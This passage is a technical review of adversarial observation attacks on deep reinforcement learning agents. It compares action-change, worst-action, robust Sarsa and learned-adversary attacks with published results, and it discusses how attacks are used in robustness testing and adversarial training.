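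In tests on simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward, the attack cut the humanoid's average reward from 5,271 to 1,140 and the one-legged hopper's from 3,168 to 1,505. The two-legged walker's reward fell only from 4,620 to 4,469, about as much as with random noise. But the walker was not robust. A different attack with the same ε, which lowered a specially trained estimate of Q-pi, cut its reward to 914, so the observations that changed the walker's actions the most were not the ones that made it fall over.

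More recent work has kept the idea and varied the measure. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, object to attacks that compute the gradient from one sampled action. Such an attack drives the policy away from that action, but a neighbouring one may serve just as well. Their method, DAPGD, maximizes the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

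distance = −ln ∫ √( π(a|s) · π(a|ŝ) ) da

The distance between two action distributions is zero when they are identical and grows as their overlap shrinks. On three simulated driving tasks, Duan and colleagues compared DAPGD with projected gradient descent (PGD), the many-step version of the gradient method, applied to sampled actions. With 100 steps each, PGD reduced the average reward in the goal-reaching task from 26.0 to 23.0, and DAPGD reduced it to 20.0. In the circle-driving task, the average reward fell from 42.1 to 40.9 under PGD and to 33.5 under DAPGD. The best of the other attacks came close to DAPGD in both tasks.

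Duan and colleagues support their method by noting that there are often several paths to a goal, so several actions may have a high probability in the same state. This is correct, but it also counts against their own objective, because an attack that moves probability from one good path to another increases the Bhattacharyya distance without making the agent perform any worse.

Such distances track the damage only loosely. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on a running internal summary of what it has seen. On a walking task, the maximal action difference attack produced an average divergence of 0.753 and reduced the reward by 1.84%. DAPGD produced almost the same divergence, 0.775, but reduced the reward by 18.79%. The attack with the largest divergence, 1.35, reduced it by 17.38%, slightly less than DAPGD.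 On Pong, by contrast, the maximal action difference attack lowered the score from 21 to 7. Wang and colleagues ran only five episodes per attack, which is too few to rank DAPGD against its near rivals but is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference at nearly equal divergence.

A larger comparison is more favourable to attacks that ignore value. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds of attack on four agents of the Dreamer family in 20 tasks. Maximizing the divergence was the most damaging attack in only 12 of the 80 combinations of agent and task, while lowering the agent's own estimate of the state's value was the most damaging in 32. Making the policy's choice as random as possible was the most damaging in another 28. Like maximizing the divergence, this attack uses only the action distribution, so attacks of that kind were the most damaging in half of the combinations.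 In the remaining eight, the most damaging attack disturbed the agent's internal summary or its model of the environment, again without using an estimate of value.

### When stable actions guarantee stable value

The best defence of the definition is a theorem by Zhang and colleagues, which limits how much value any attacker can take from a policy whose actions hardly change. It uses the total variation distance, which for two distributions over a list of actions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. Let D be the largest such distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s), and let R_max be the largest absolute reward. Then in every state

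value lost to the strongest attacker ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · R_max · D

The proof treats the victim under attack as a second policy, which draws its action in state s from π(·|ν(s)). An earlier result on constrained policy optimization bounds the difference in value between two policies by the sum of two terms. The first term accounts for the different rewards the two policies collect in the same states, and gives the 1 in the brackets. The second accounts for the different states their actions lead to, and gives the much larger γ/(1−γ)².

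With γ = 0.99, a common choice, (1−γ)² is 0.0001 and the constant is 2 · 9,901, or about 19,800 times R_max. But if rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, every value lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so no attack can reduce the value by more than 200 times R_max. The theorem therefore gives a tighter bound only if D is below 200/19,800, or about 0.01, which means the attacker can shift no more than about one percent of the victim's action probability in any state.

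One might suspect that the constant is just the product of a careless proof. It is not, as a simple task shows. An agent earns R_max at every step, unless it takes one fatal action, after which it gets −R_max for ever. On clean observations it never takes this action, and under attack it takes it with probability D at each step. Its loss is then

2 · D · R_max / ((1−γ) · (1−γ+γD))

With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, this is about 100 times R_max, half of all that the agent could lose. A one-percent lapse is ruinous if the agent has hundreds of chances to make it and can never recover. (For very small D the loss approaches 20,000 · D · R_max, so the published constant is in fact about 1% too low. Replacing it with 2/(1−γ)² puts this right.)

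For a deterministic policy with a finite list of actions, D can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 if no permitted observation changes any action, in which case the attacker can do nothing. If an action changes in even one state, D is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of any size. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) keeps the constant but averages the distance over the states that the policy visits, so an unstable state that the policy almost never reaches adds little to the average.

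The theorem has been more useful as a guide to training than as a numerical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty during training for any perturbation that changes the action distribution. For a DQN, they treat the action it ranks highest on the clean input as the "correct" label, as in defending a classifier. In Bank Heist, an attack with ε = 1/255 cut an ordinary DQN's score from 1,308 to 56. A DQN trained with the penalty scored 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 with one. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds on the same attack model and bounds of this type.

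Stable actions therefore guarantee a stable value, but the value can also stay stable when the actions change. In the earlier example of a cart that passes the obstacle on a random side, the harmless shift from 50:50 to 90:10 has a total variation distance of 0.4, while the harmful shift to a 10% chance of going straight has a distance of 0.1. A defender who penalizes both in proportion to the distance penalizes the harmless change four times as heavily.

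A policy's value can also be stable without being good. Zhang and colleagues describe a task with three states and two actions. The policy that is best without an attacker has a value of 100 in every state, but this falls to 0 when an attacker can show it any state in place of the true one. A policy that ignores its observations and chooses between the two actions with equal probability has a value of 50 with or without the attacker. No perturbation can change its action probabilities, so D is 0, even though half of its choices in every state are wrong.

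## Wrong as the lowest-valued action

When several actions are good, one of the others may still be clearly the worst, as going straight is when the cart faces the obstacle. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore defined an attack by the bad action it induces, not by the good action it prevents. By their definition, an adversarial attack is any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action in its current state, which is the one with the lowest Q-value:

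a_w = argmin over a of Q(s, a)

Image classification has no equivalent, they note, because there is no worst possible image. The definition also avoids two mistakes of the action-change definition. Under Q*, an attack no longer counts as a success when it induces a right turn at the obstacle or steers the victim away from a crate it would otherwise have hit.

### A targeted attack on the worst action

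Once the attacker has found a_w in the true state s, it can serve as the target label in an ordinary targeted attack. The attacker looks for an observation ŝ that makes this loss small:

J(ŝ) = −log π(a_w | ŝ)

For a DQN, the probabilities again come from applying the softmax function to the action values. Huang and colleagues' loss instead lowers the probability of the victim's usual action. Other actions gain the lost probability, but Pattanaik and colleagues point out that the worst action need not be one of them. On the clean image of the obstacle, the cart's victim outputs 10 for left, 0 for straight and 3 for right. Suppose that an altered image changes these to 9, 0 and 11. The probability of left falls from 0.999 to 0.12, and the lost probability goes to right. The probability of straight, the worst action, also falls, to about a third of its former value.

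The gradient of the new loss is

∇J = Σ over a of π(a) · (∇Q(a) − ∇Q(a_w))

At the obstacle, the policy assigns nearly all the probability to left, so the first step mostly lowers the output for left relative to that for straight. The untargeted step, by contrast, mainly favoured right.

Raising the probability of the worst action may still achieve nothing. A DQN takes the action with the highest value, so if the probability of straight rises from almost 0 to 0.3 while left keeps the rest, the cart still goes left. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore check what each perturbation makes the victim do. Their simplest attack needs no gradient:

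1. Add random noise to the observation, within the permitted distance.
2. Find the action that the victim takes on the noisy observation.
3. Look up the value of that action in the true state.
4. Repeat a set number of times, and show the victim the noisy observation whose action had the lowest value.

A second version takes steps of random length in the direction that lowers J and applies the same check. A third follows the gradient for the same number of steps and shows the victim the final result without checking it.

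They tested the attacks in 2017 on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving a weak car up a hill. The gradient attack with the check did the most damage. Random noise with the check came second, ahead of the unchecked gradient attack and the method of Huang and colleagues. The check thus mattered more than the gradient, but these tasks favour random search because an observation has only four numbers in the first task and two in the second. Random tries would cover far less of the space around a screen image.

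### Values in the true state

The third step above uses the value of the action in the true state, where the agent will carry it out. Zhang and colleagues found a slip on this point in the gradient attack for continuous actions. It computed its direction from Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), as if the false observation were the real situation, although the later check used the true state. They corrected the update to

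sₖ₊₁ = proj( sₖ − η · ∇Q(s₀, π(sₖ)) )

where s₀ is the true state, sₖ is the altered observation after k steps, η is the step size, and "proj" brings the result back into B(s₀). The gradient is with respect to sₖ, which affects the value only through the action.

In the cart example, an image in which a crash looks unavoidable has a value of 0, the lowest possible. But the image doesn't induce a bad action if the victim happens to steer left in response, because steering left takes it safely past the real obstacle.

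Some training algorithms, such as PPO, learn state values but not action values. Attackers of such policies have often looked for an observation with a low state value instead, which has the same flaw. This substitute can still work, as in CIVA, an attack on DreamerV3 by Wang and colleagues. CIVA first records perturbations that lower the agent's value estimate and extracts 32 main directions from them. During play, it searches only combinations of these directions. On the walking task, it reduced the reward by 26%, more than any of the five other attacks they tried. The substitute likely works here because DreamerV3 computes its action and its value estimate from the same internal summary, so a perturbation that disturbs one tends to disturb the other.

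### When the choice of action matters

Every state has a lowest-valued action, even if taking it does little harm. On open floor, it is a needless swerve that lowers the return by 0.1, and when the crash is unavoidable, all three actions tie for lowest. An attacker who wants to interfere rarely, perhaps to avoid detection, must also know how much the choice of action matters in each state, which the value gap measures.

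The strategically timed attack of Lin and colleagues builds on this idea. Ideally, the attacker would choose the few steps at which interference costs the agent the most reward. But an episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose them, so Lin and colleagues use a simple rule. They compute how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite, and attack when this preference c(s) reaches a threshold β. For a policy that outputs probabilities, such as one trained with A3C,

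c(s) = max over a of π(a | s) − min over a of π(a | s)

For a DQN, they divide the action values by a temperature T, turn them into probabilities p(a) with the softmax function, and take the same difference:

c(s) = max over a of p(a) − min over a of p(a)

The temperature T, set to 1, controls how strongly differences in value affect the probabilities. At each chosen step, the attack applies Carlini and Wagner's method with the least preferred action as the target.

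They tested the attack on A3C and DQN agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step.

For the cart, using Q* and T = 1, the second formula gives:

| True state | Value gap | p(left) | p(straight) | p(right) | Preference c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
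| Obstacle ahead | 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Crash unavoidable | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker would correctly interfere only at the obstacle. However, c can differ greatly from the value gap. If the cart had ten safe steering angles and one fatal one, each safe angle would get a probability of 0.1 and c would be only 0.1, although the gap would still be 10. c also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplied all rewards by 100 and the attacker kept T = 1, c would rise to almost 1 on open floor and stay at 0.5 at the obstacle. The attacker would then prefer causing a swerve to causing a crash. Using the value gap avoids both problems, although its threshold still has to match the reward scale.

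The formula based on policy probabilities has a more basic fault. Lin and colleagues reason that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when all actions are equally good, and strongly prefers one action when taking it is critical. But ordinary training rewards the agent for taking the best action even when it is only slightly better than the others. A victim may go straight on open floor with probability 0.98 and swerve to either side with probability 0.01, which gives c = 0.97. If it passes an obstacle on either side with equal probability, c is only 0.5. The formula therefore gives open floor the higher score, although the choice of action matters more at the obstacle. Probabilities follow values more closely when training also rewards randomness, as A3C does slightly and maximum-entropy methods do more strongly.

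Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object that the rule considers the effect of only one step and doesn't work for continuous actions. Their attack, which predicts the damage several steps ahead, needed to attack at only one step in a car-racing simulator and two in Pong.

Other researchers choose the moment of attack differently. According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), Kos and Song attack only when the critic's estimate of the state's value is above a threshold. This rule excludes the unavoidable crash but cannot distinguish open floor from the obstacle, since both states are worth 10. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) recommends attacking in states where the Q-values vary little between actions. For the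 cart, that rule would select the unavoidable crash first, where the attack cannot reduce the reward. *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the published rules "quite opposite" and links the low-variance rule to stealth. The low-variance rule also makes attacks easier, because the victim's choice is easier to change when the values are close. A damaging attack needs a state where the choice of action greatly affects the reward and where some permitted observation leads the victim to choose a bad action.

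### Ranking the actions within reach

An attacker may be unable to make the victim take the worst action. Suppose B(s) at the obstacle contains images on which the victim goes left or right, but none on which it goes straight. An attacker who tries only to make the victim go straight then fails, even though making it turn right would reduce this victim's expected return by 7.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) describes an observation attack as a way of replacing the victim's policy with another one from a limited set. The perturbation set determines which policies are in that set. Within it, the attacker needs to rank the available actions rather than aim at a single target. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) writes this choice as a formula for an agent that follows Q*. For a deterministic victim π in general, it becomes

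ν(s) = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of Q(s, π(ŝ))

The sampling attack of Pattanaik and colleagues approximates this formula. It keeps the worst action it has found, even if the state has a worse one. Their procedure is therefore better than their definition, which covers only one action.

For a stochastic policy, the attacker should compare the expected values of the whole action distributions. Suppose one image makes the victim go straight with probability 10% and left with 90%, while another makes it go straight with 5% and right with 95%. Under the definition, the first image is the better attack because it gives the worst action a higher probability. But by the victim's values, the expected return is 9 with the first image and 2.85 with the second, so the second does far more damage.

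### Optimal values and the victim's own values

Both images in the last example seem only mildly harmful under Q*, with expected values of 9 and 9.5, and their order is the reverse of that under Q-pi. The difference comes entirely from the value of going right, which is 10 under Q* and 3 under Q-pi.

Similar Q* values therefore do not imply that every policy will do equally well, as *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) warns. Q-pi has a further advantage for an attacker, because its losses add up exactly to the damage. Write V-pi(s) for the victim's expected return from s without an attack, and define the loss at step t as

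lossₜ = V-pi(sₜ) − Q-pi(sₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the action that the victim takes under attack. By the definition of Q-pi,

Q-pi(sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ + γ · V-pi(sₜ₊₁)]

If we substitute this into each loss, multiply the loss at step t by γᵗ and add them all up, every V-pi term except the first cancels against the one from the step before. This leaves

V-pi(s₀) − expected return under attack = E[loss₀ + γ·loss₁ + γ²·loss₂ + …]

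The average is over runs under attack. The equation holds whether the attacker interferes once or at every step, as long as episodes end or rewards are bounded and discounted. The same calculation with Q* gives the total shortfall from optimal play, including the shortfall the victim would have had without the attack.

For the cart, both calculations give a total loss of 7 when the attacker makes it go right, but they place the loss differently. Q-pi places all 7 at the obstacle, because its value for going right includes the victim's usual driving afterwards. Q* places none at the obstacle and all 7 in the right-hand passage, where the victim makes its own mistakes. An attacker choosing which observation to show needs Q-pi, but an engineer looking for the faulty behaviour may learn more from Q*.

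Each action affects which states the attacker can exploit next, so the most damaging sequence may begin with an action that lowers the policy's expected return only slightly. The equation therefore doesn't imply that an attacker should always induce the action with the lowest Q-pi.

### Errors in the learned values

An attacker normally has only estimates of these values, and the estimates tend to be least accurate for the worst actions, which are the ones this definition has to identify. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (Nagarajan, Daley et al., 2026) notes that most methods update each action's value separately, using experience of that action. A competent agent rarely takes terrible actions, so it has few chances to learn how bad they are. If the cart's critic has almost no experience of going straight at an obstacle, it may still estimate the value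 of doing so as 4. If it also estimates the value of going right as 3, the attacker would pick right as the worst action and send the cart round the obstacle instead of into it.

Differences between action values can also be small compared with the values themselves. Nagarajan and colleagues cite an earlier measurement from Seaquest, where the average action value was 15 but the average difference between the best two actions was 0.04. A 1% error in one estimate could reverse their order. Nagarajan and colleagues also found that DQN overestimated its returns in all 57 Atari games they tested. Overestimation can change the ranking of actions only if it is larger for some actions than for others.

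*Counteractive RL* (2026) shows that in states where the network has had too few updates, taking the lowest-valued action earns almost the same reward as taking a random one. An attack can push the victim into such unfamiliar states, where the attack's later choices of "worst" action may be little better than guesses.

### The robust Sarsa attack

Zhang and colleagues respond to these problems by training a new critic for the attack. They keep the victim fixed, run it without interference, and record each state and action, the reward, and the next state and action. This sequence gives the Sarsa algorithm its name (state, action, reward, state, action). The new critic learns Q-pi by minimizing the squared error

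[ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]²

The target uses the action a′ that the victim took next, so the critic learns the value of following the victim's policy rather than an optimal one. The attacker doesn't need the critic from the victim's training, and the method also works for PPO.

A critic may fit the recorded data well and still give misleading gradients, for example if its estimate drops sharply after a tiny change in the action that would have no such effect in reality. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

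λ · max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The penalty discourages large changes in value between neighbouring actions, and λ sets its weight. The attacker then uses the trained critic in the corrected gradient update given earlier.

The following table gives average rewards for PPO policies that control simulated robots. The third column gives rewards under the attack that searches for an observation with a low state value.

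| Robot | No attack | Low state value | Sarsa without penalty | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 2,757 | 779 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,589 | 2,225 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 716 | 1,036 |

The walker and humanoid would have seemed robust if tested only with the attack in the third column. The penalty helped the attack on the first two robots but not on the humanoid. On another task, balancing a pole with a policy trained by the algorithm DDPG, the attack without the penalty left the victim's perfect score of 1,000 unchanged, while the attack with the penalty reduced it to 92.

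The new critic still learns only from what the victim does. This is often enough for robots with continuous controls, because the attacker mainly needs to know which small changes of action make the outcome worse. In the cart example, a victim that never drives straight at obstacles provides no data on the result of doing so. The cart can only go left, straight or right, so smoothing over neighbouring actions does not help.

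An attacker with a simulator could fill this gap by placing the cart at the obstacle, forcing each action once, and letting the victim drive on. The average return over a hundred such runs for going right would usually be within 1 of the true Q-pi of 3. But these runs would cover only one state, and the attacker would have to repeat them wherever the critic lacked data.

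## Wrong as part of the most damaging episode

Worst-action attacks rank actions by their value, assuming that the victim sees clean observations afterwards. An attacker who keeps interfering can sometimes do more harm by first inducing an action that would do less harm on its own. Suppose the warehouse cart reaches a junction with three routes, and the attacker can use an altered image to make it take any of them. Route A, the main aisle, is worth 10. Route B, a long detour, is worth 6. Route C, a ramp without a railing, is worth 8 if the victim then sees clean images, but a second altered image shown while the cart is on the ramp makes it drive over the edge.

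| Route | Value if the attacker then stops | Value if the attacker continues |
|---|---|---|
| A, main aisle | 10 | 10 |
| B, long detour | 6 | 6 |
| C, ramp | 8 | 0 |

On the clean image, the victim takes route A. A one-step attack uses Q-pi, the middle column, and induces B. The run is then worth 6, and no later perturbation changes that. An attacker who plans ahead induces C, perturbs the image again on the ramp, and leaves the victim with 0. Measured by Q-pi, taking route B loses the victim 4 at once, while taking route C loses 2 at the junction and 8 on the ramp.

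Some researchers therefore define the attack by the whole episode. The strongest attack is the rule ν for choosing altered observations that leaves the victim with the lowest expected return:

ν* = argmin over ν of E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Under this definition, no action is wrong by itself. Driving up the ramp is part of the most damaging episode only because of what the attacker can do there. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* calls attackers who consider one step at a time "myopic" and contrasts them with one who leads the victim into a trap. But if the attacker could interfere only once, its best choice would be to induce B.

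### The attacker's own decision problem

Comparing every possible rule ν would be hopeless. With only 20 states and 5 permitted observations in each, there are 5²⁰ rules, or about 95 trillion. But Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that when the victim is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- The state is the true state s.
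- The attacker's action is the altered observation ŝ, chosen from B(s).
- The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, −Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · R(s, a).
- The next state is s′ with probability Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a).

The attacker treats the victim as part of the environment, like the friction of the cart's wheels. Zhang and colleagues used the same construction in 2020 to apply the standard results about MDPs to the attacker's problem. Under the usual conditions, a single deterministic attack rule does the most damage from every starting state.

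They also showed how to compute the damage. Start with any guess V for the victim's expected return in each state under the strongest attack, and repeatedly replace it with

(LV)(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · ( R(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] )

This Bellman operator L takes a minimum over observations instead of the maximum over actions in the equation for Q*. The victim's policy then determines which actions each observation leads to.

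The procedure converges to the same final values from every starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, their averages of V(s′) for a given observation also differ by at most d. The rewards are the same in both calculations, so the two results differ by at most γ·d. Taking the minimum over observations cannot widen this difference, because if each number in one list is within γ·d of its partner in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists are also within γ·d of each other. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by at most γ, and convergence follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error to 1% of its original size.

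The argument requires γ below 1, but the cart's task has no discounting. Because its runs end, we can work backwards from the end instead. On the ramp, the attacker chooses between leaving the cart with 8 and leaving it with 0, so the ramp is worth 0 under attack. At the junction, the attacker then chooses between 10, 6 and 0.

Let Q̃(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in the true state s if the strongest attack continues afterwards. For a deterministic victim, the strongest attack is

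ν*(s) = argmin over ŝ in B(s) of Q̃(s, π(ŝ))

This is the formula for ranking the actions within reach, with Q̃ in place of Q-pi. An attacker who knows Q̃ can choose perturbations one step at a time and still plan ahead, because Q̃ accounts for the effects of later perturbations.

All this assumes that the victim stays fixed, since finding the best defence against such an attacker is a different and harder problem. It also assumes that the victim chooses its action from the current observation alone. If the victim remembers earlier observations, the attacker's state has to include that memory. Memory can also weaken attacks that treat each frame separately. Wang and colleagues point out that the running summary of an agent like DreamerV3 smooths out isolated pixel noise, so the effect of such attacks hardly builds up over a long episode.

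### Learning the attack

Larger tasks have too many states and observations to go through them all, so researchers train the attacker by reinforcement learning, using the negative of the victim's reward. The attacker needs to see the states and the victim's rewards but not the victim's network.

Learning the attack is difficult because the attacker's "action" is a whole observation, which may be an image. Russo and Proutiere used DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, and added a final layer that brings each perturbation back within the permitted distance. They compared this learned attack with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, which they regarded as a "first-order approximation" of an optimal attack because it relies on the values of the undisturbed victim. At ε = 0.05, the learned attack reduced a DQN policy's reward by 49.9% in the hill-climbing car task, compared with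 14.5% for the gradient attack. In the pole-balancing task, the reductions were 16.5% and 6.3%. In a simulated moon landing with continuous controls, the learned attack reduced the victim's reward by 17.9%, while the gradient attack had almost no effect.

For Pong, they reduced the screen to four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two paddles, and let the attacker shift one number by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the attack lowered the victim's score from the maximum to near the minimum. The reduction made the search manageable, but someone had to know in advance which four numbers mattered.

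*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) begins with a grid small enough to solve exactly. The agent's policy was optimal and used no neural network, so there were no approximation errors to exploit. The attacker could only report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one, but it still kept the agent from its goal and repeatedly drove it into a trap.

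They then trained a neural network to attack PPO policies for simulated robots. They called this attacker "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may not find the true minimum. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* later ran another planned attack on the same tasks. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes. The third column is the maximal action difference attack, and the last is the later planned attack, which uses two components called the director and the actor.

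| Robot | No attack | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary (2021) | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The negative rewards came from the learned adversary making HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant run backwards, whereas under robust Sarsa they more or less stopped moving.

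The difference may not be due entirely to planning, because the attackers also learn from different data. The critic in robust Sarsa is trained only on undisturbed runs, so its estimates are unreliable in the unusual states into which an attack pushes the robot. The learned adversary trains in those states. Isolating the effect of planning would require giving a one-step attacker a Q-pi that is accurate there too.

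### Choosing a direction and finding the perturbation

The director and actor of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* divide up the attacker's problem. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, whereas its screen images contain thousands of pixel values. It is much easier to learn which action would be harmful than to learn a harmful image directly. At each step, the attack proceeds as follows:

1. The director, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, looks at the true state and chooses a direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities.
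2. The actor, an ordinary optimization procedure, searches B(s) for the observation that pushes them as far as possible in that direction.
3. The victim acts on this observation, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

For a deterministic victim, the director selects an action, and the actor carries out a targeted attack to induce it. At the junction, a well-trained director would select the ramp, and on the ramp it would select the turn that takes the cart over the edge. The target is a particular action, as in the attack on the worst action, but the director has learned which action to target from the outcomes of whole episodes.

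The paper proves that this division can still produce an optimal attack in principle, since some optimal attack always pushes the victim's probabilities as far as B(s) allows in some direction. The proof assumes that the actor solves its search exactly, but the actor can't guarantee this when the victim is a neural network. The actor also needs access to the victim's network, unlike the learned adversary of 2021.

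The gain was largest on images. The next table gives the average scores of DQN policies over 1,000 episodes, with no pixel changed by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Game | No attack | Huang and colleagues | Pattanaik and colleagues | Learned adversary (2021) | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| Road Runner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
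| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |

The adversary that had to produce whole images did worse here than the one-step attacks, although it had the right objective. It trained for as many steps as the director but had not found a good attack by the end. A correct objective therefore helps only if the attacker can search well enough. In Seaquest, even the director and actor together barely beat an improved version of Huang and colleagues' one-step attack, with a score of 2,304 against 2,337 (lower is better for the attacker).

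Later work has kept the objective and changed how the attacker distributes its perturbation across the observation. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked a wheeled robot in a navigation task. The robot still reached its goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over its sensors, but it ran into hazards and failed when they concentrated the same amount on the forward-facing sensors. Their method, STAR, takes the direction of the perturbation from a gradient and learns which parts of the observation to change most.

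On two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, STAR reduced the reward by 33.9% and 45.4%. The best of eight gradient attacks taken from image classification reduced it by 28.4% and 38.2%. The comparison included neither of the planned attacks in the tables above, so we can't conclude from it whether STAR is stronger than they are.

The paper also derives a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, but neither is useful. Both depend on the sum of the changes in all the action probabilities, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack. The necessary condition therefore holds for every attack, and the sufficient condition holds only for an attack that leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged.

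*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise minimizes the victim's cumulative reward, using perturbations that are linked across time steps.

### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

The most damaging attack is useful for testing a policy but can be a poor choice for adversarial training, in which an agent practises under attack to become robust. Suppose the attacker blacks out the image whenever the cart is on the ramp, so that no policy could steer safely. Every action there leads to about the same poor result, and the agent cannot learn which ones are better. It can still learn to avoid the ramp if there is another route, but if the ramp is the only way to the goal, it may never receive a reward. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* describes the same dilemma. Perturbations that are too strong can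 make the task unsolvable, and the agent learns little from those that are too weak.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limit how much an attack may destroy. They call an attack ξ α-reward-preserving for a state s and action a if

Q_ξ(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α · [ Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a) ]

Q_clean is the action's value without an attack, Q_worst its value under the strongest attack, and Q_ξ its value under ξ. Each value is for a policy that has adapted as well as possible to those conditions. Setting α = 0 permits every attack, while α = 1 permits only attacks to which a policy can adapt without any loss. If the ramp is worth 8 on clean images and 0 under the strongest attack, then α = 0.6 requires that a well-adapted policy could still earn 4.8. The attacker may blur the image, but it has to leave enough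 detail for a policy to cross in at least 60% of runs. The current victim may still do much worse than a well-adapted policy, but it can learn to make up the difference.

The value of α also affects which routes the agent learns to prefer. The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the gain under the strongest attack is more than α/(1−α) times the loss in normal conditions. At α = 0.5 the gain has to exceed the loss, and at α = 0.8 it has to be more than four times as large.

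Nobody can compute these optimal values for a large task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with a slowly updated copy of the agent. They take the direction of the perturbation from an existing gradient attack. A critic then estimates the return for 40 possible strengths, and the method finds the largest that satisfies the condition. During training, it draws the actual strength at random, usually below this limit, so that the critic also trains on other cases.

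The method was tested by further training a HalfCheetah policy under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good returns over a wide range of perturbation strengths, with the best results at 0.6. Agents trained against a single fixed strength did well mainly at that strength. Agents trained against random strengths did well over a wider range, but got lower returns than the agent trained with α = 0.6, with or without an attack. The evidence comes from one robot and three training runs per setting.

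### Unknown minima, shared blame and missing harms

If a learned attacker reduces the victim's return to 2,500, the worst possible return is at most 2,500, but it may be far lower because a better attacker may exist. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained an Ant policy to resist attacks by penalizing action changes, and it still earned 2,511 under the learned adversary of 2021. Another Ant policy, trained in alternation with such an adversary, earned 3,765. According to *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, the director and actor reduced these returns to −1,296 and 220, respectively, with the same ε.

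The newest attacker isn't always the strongest. A Hopper policy trained against the director and actor earned a return of 2,521 under that attack but only 1,529 under the older learned adversary. For this reason, in 2021 Zhang and colleagues ran hundreds of adversaries against each agent and reported the lowest return. This gives a tighter upper bound on the worst-case return, though the true worst case may be lower.

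The minimum also depends on the perturbation set. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that defences based on diffusion models (image generators that can also remove noise) mitigate attacks bounded by a distance ε, even when ε is large. An agent with such a defence may earn a high return under the strongest attack in that set yet remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes what the image shows.

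An engineer cannot tell from a low return alone which step caused the loss. The run that ends at the foot of the ramp needed both perturbations to crash. Removing the one at the junction would have restored the full 10, and removing the one on the ramp would have restored 8. Q-pi assigns a loss of 2 to the junction and 8 to the ramp, but Q̃ assigns no loss to either step, since with the attacker in place the run was already worth 0 when the cart reached the junction. Whether driving up the ramp belongs to the most damaging episode also depends on which images the attacker can show later. If B(s) contained no harmful image on the ramp, route C would be worth 8 and the attacker would induce route B instead. Driving up the ramp would then no longer be part of the most damaging episode, although nothing about the junction had changed.

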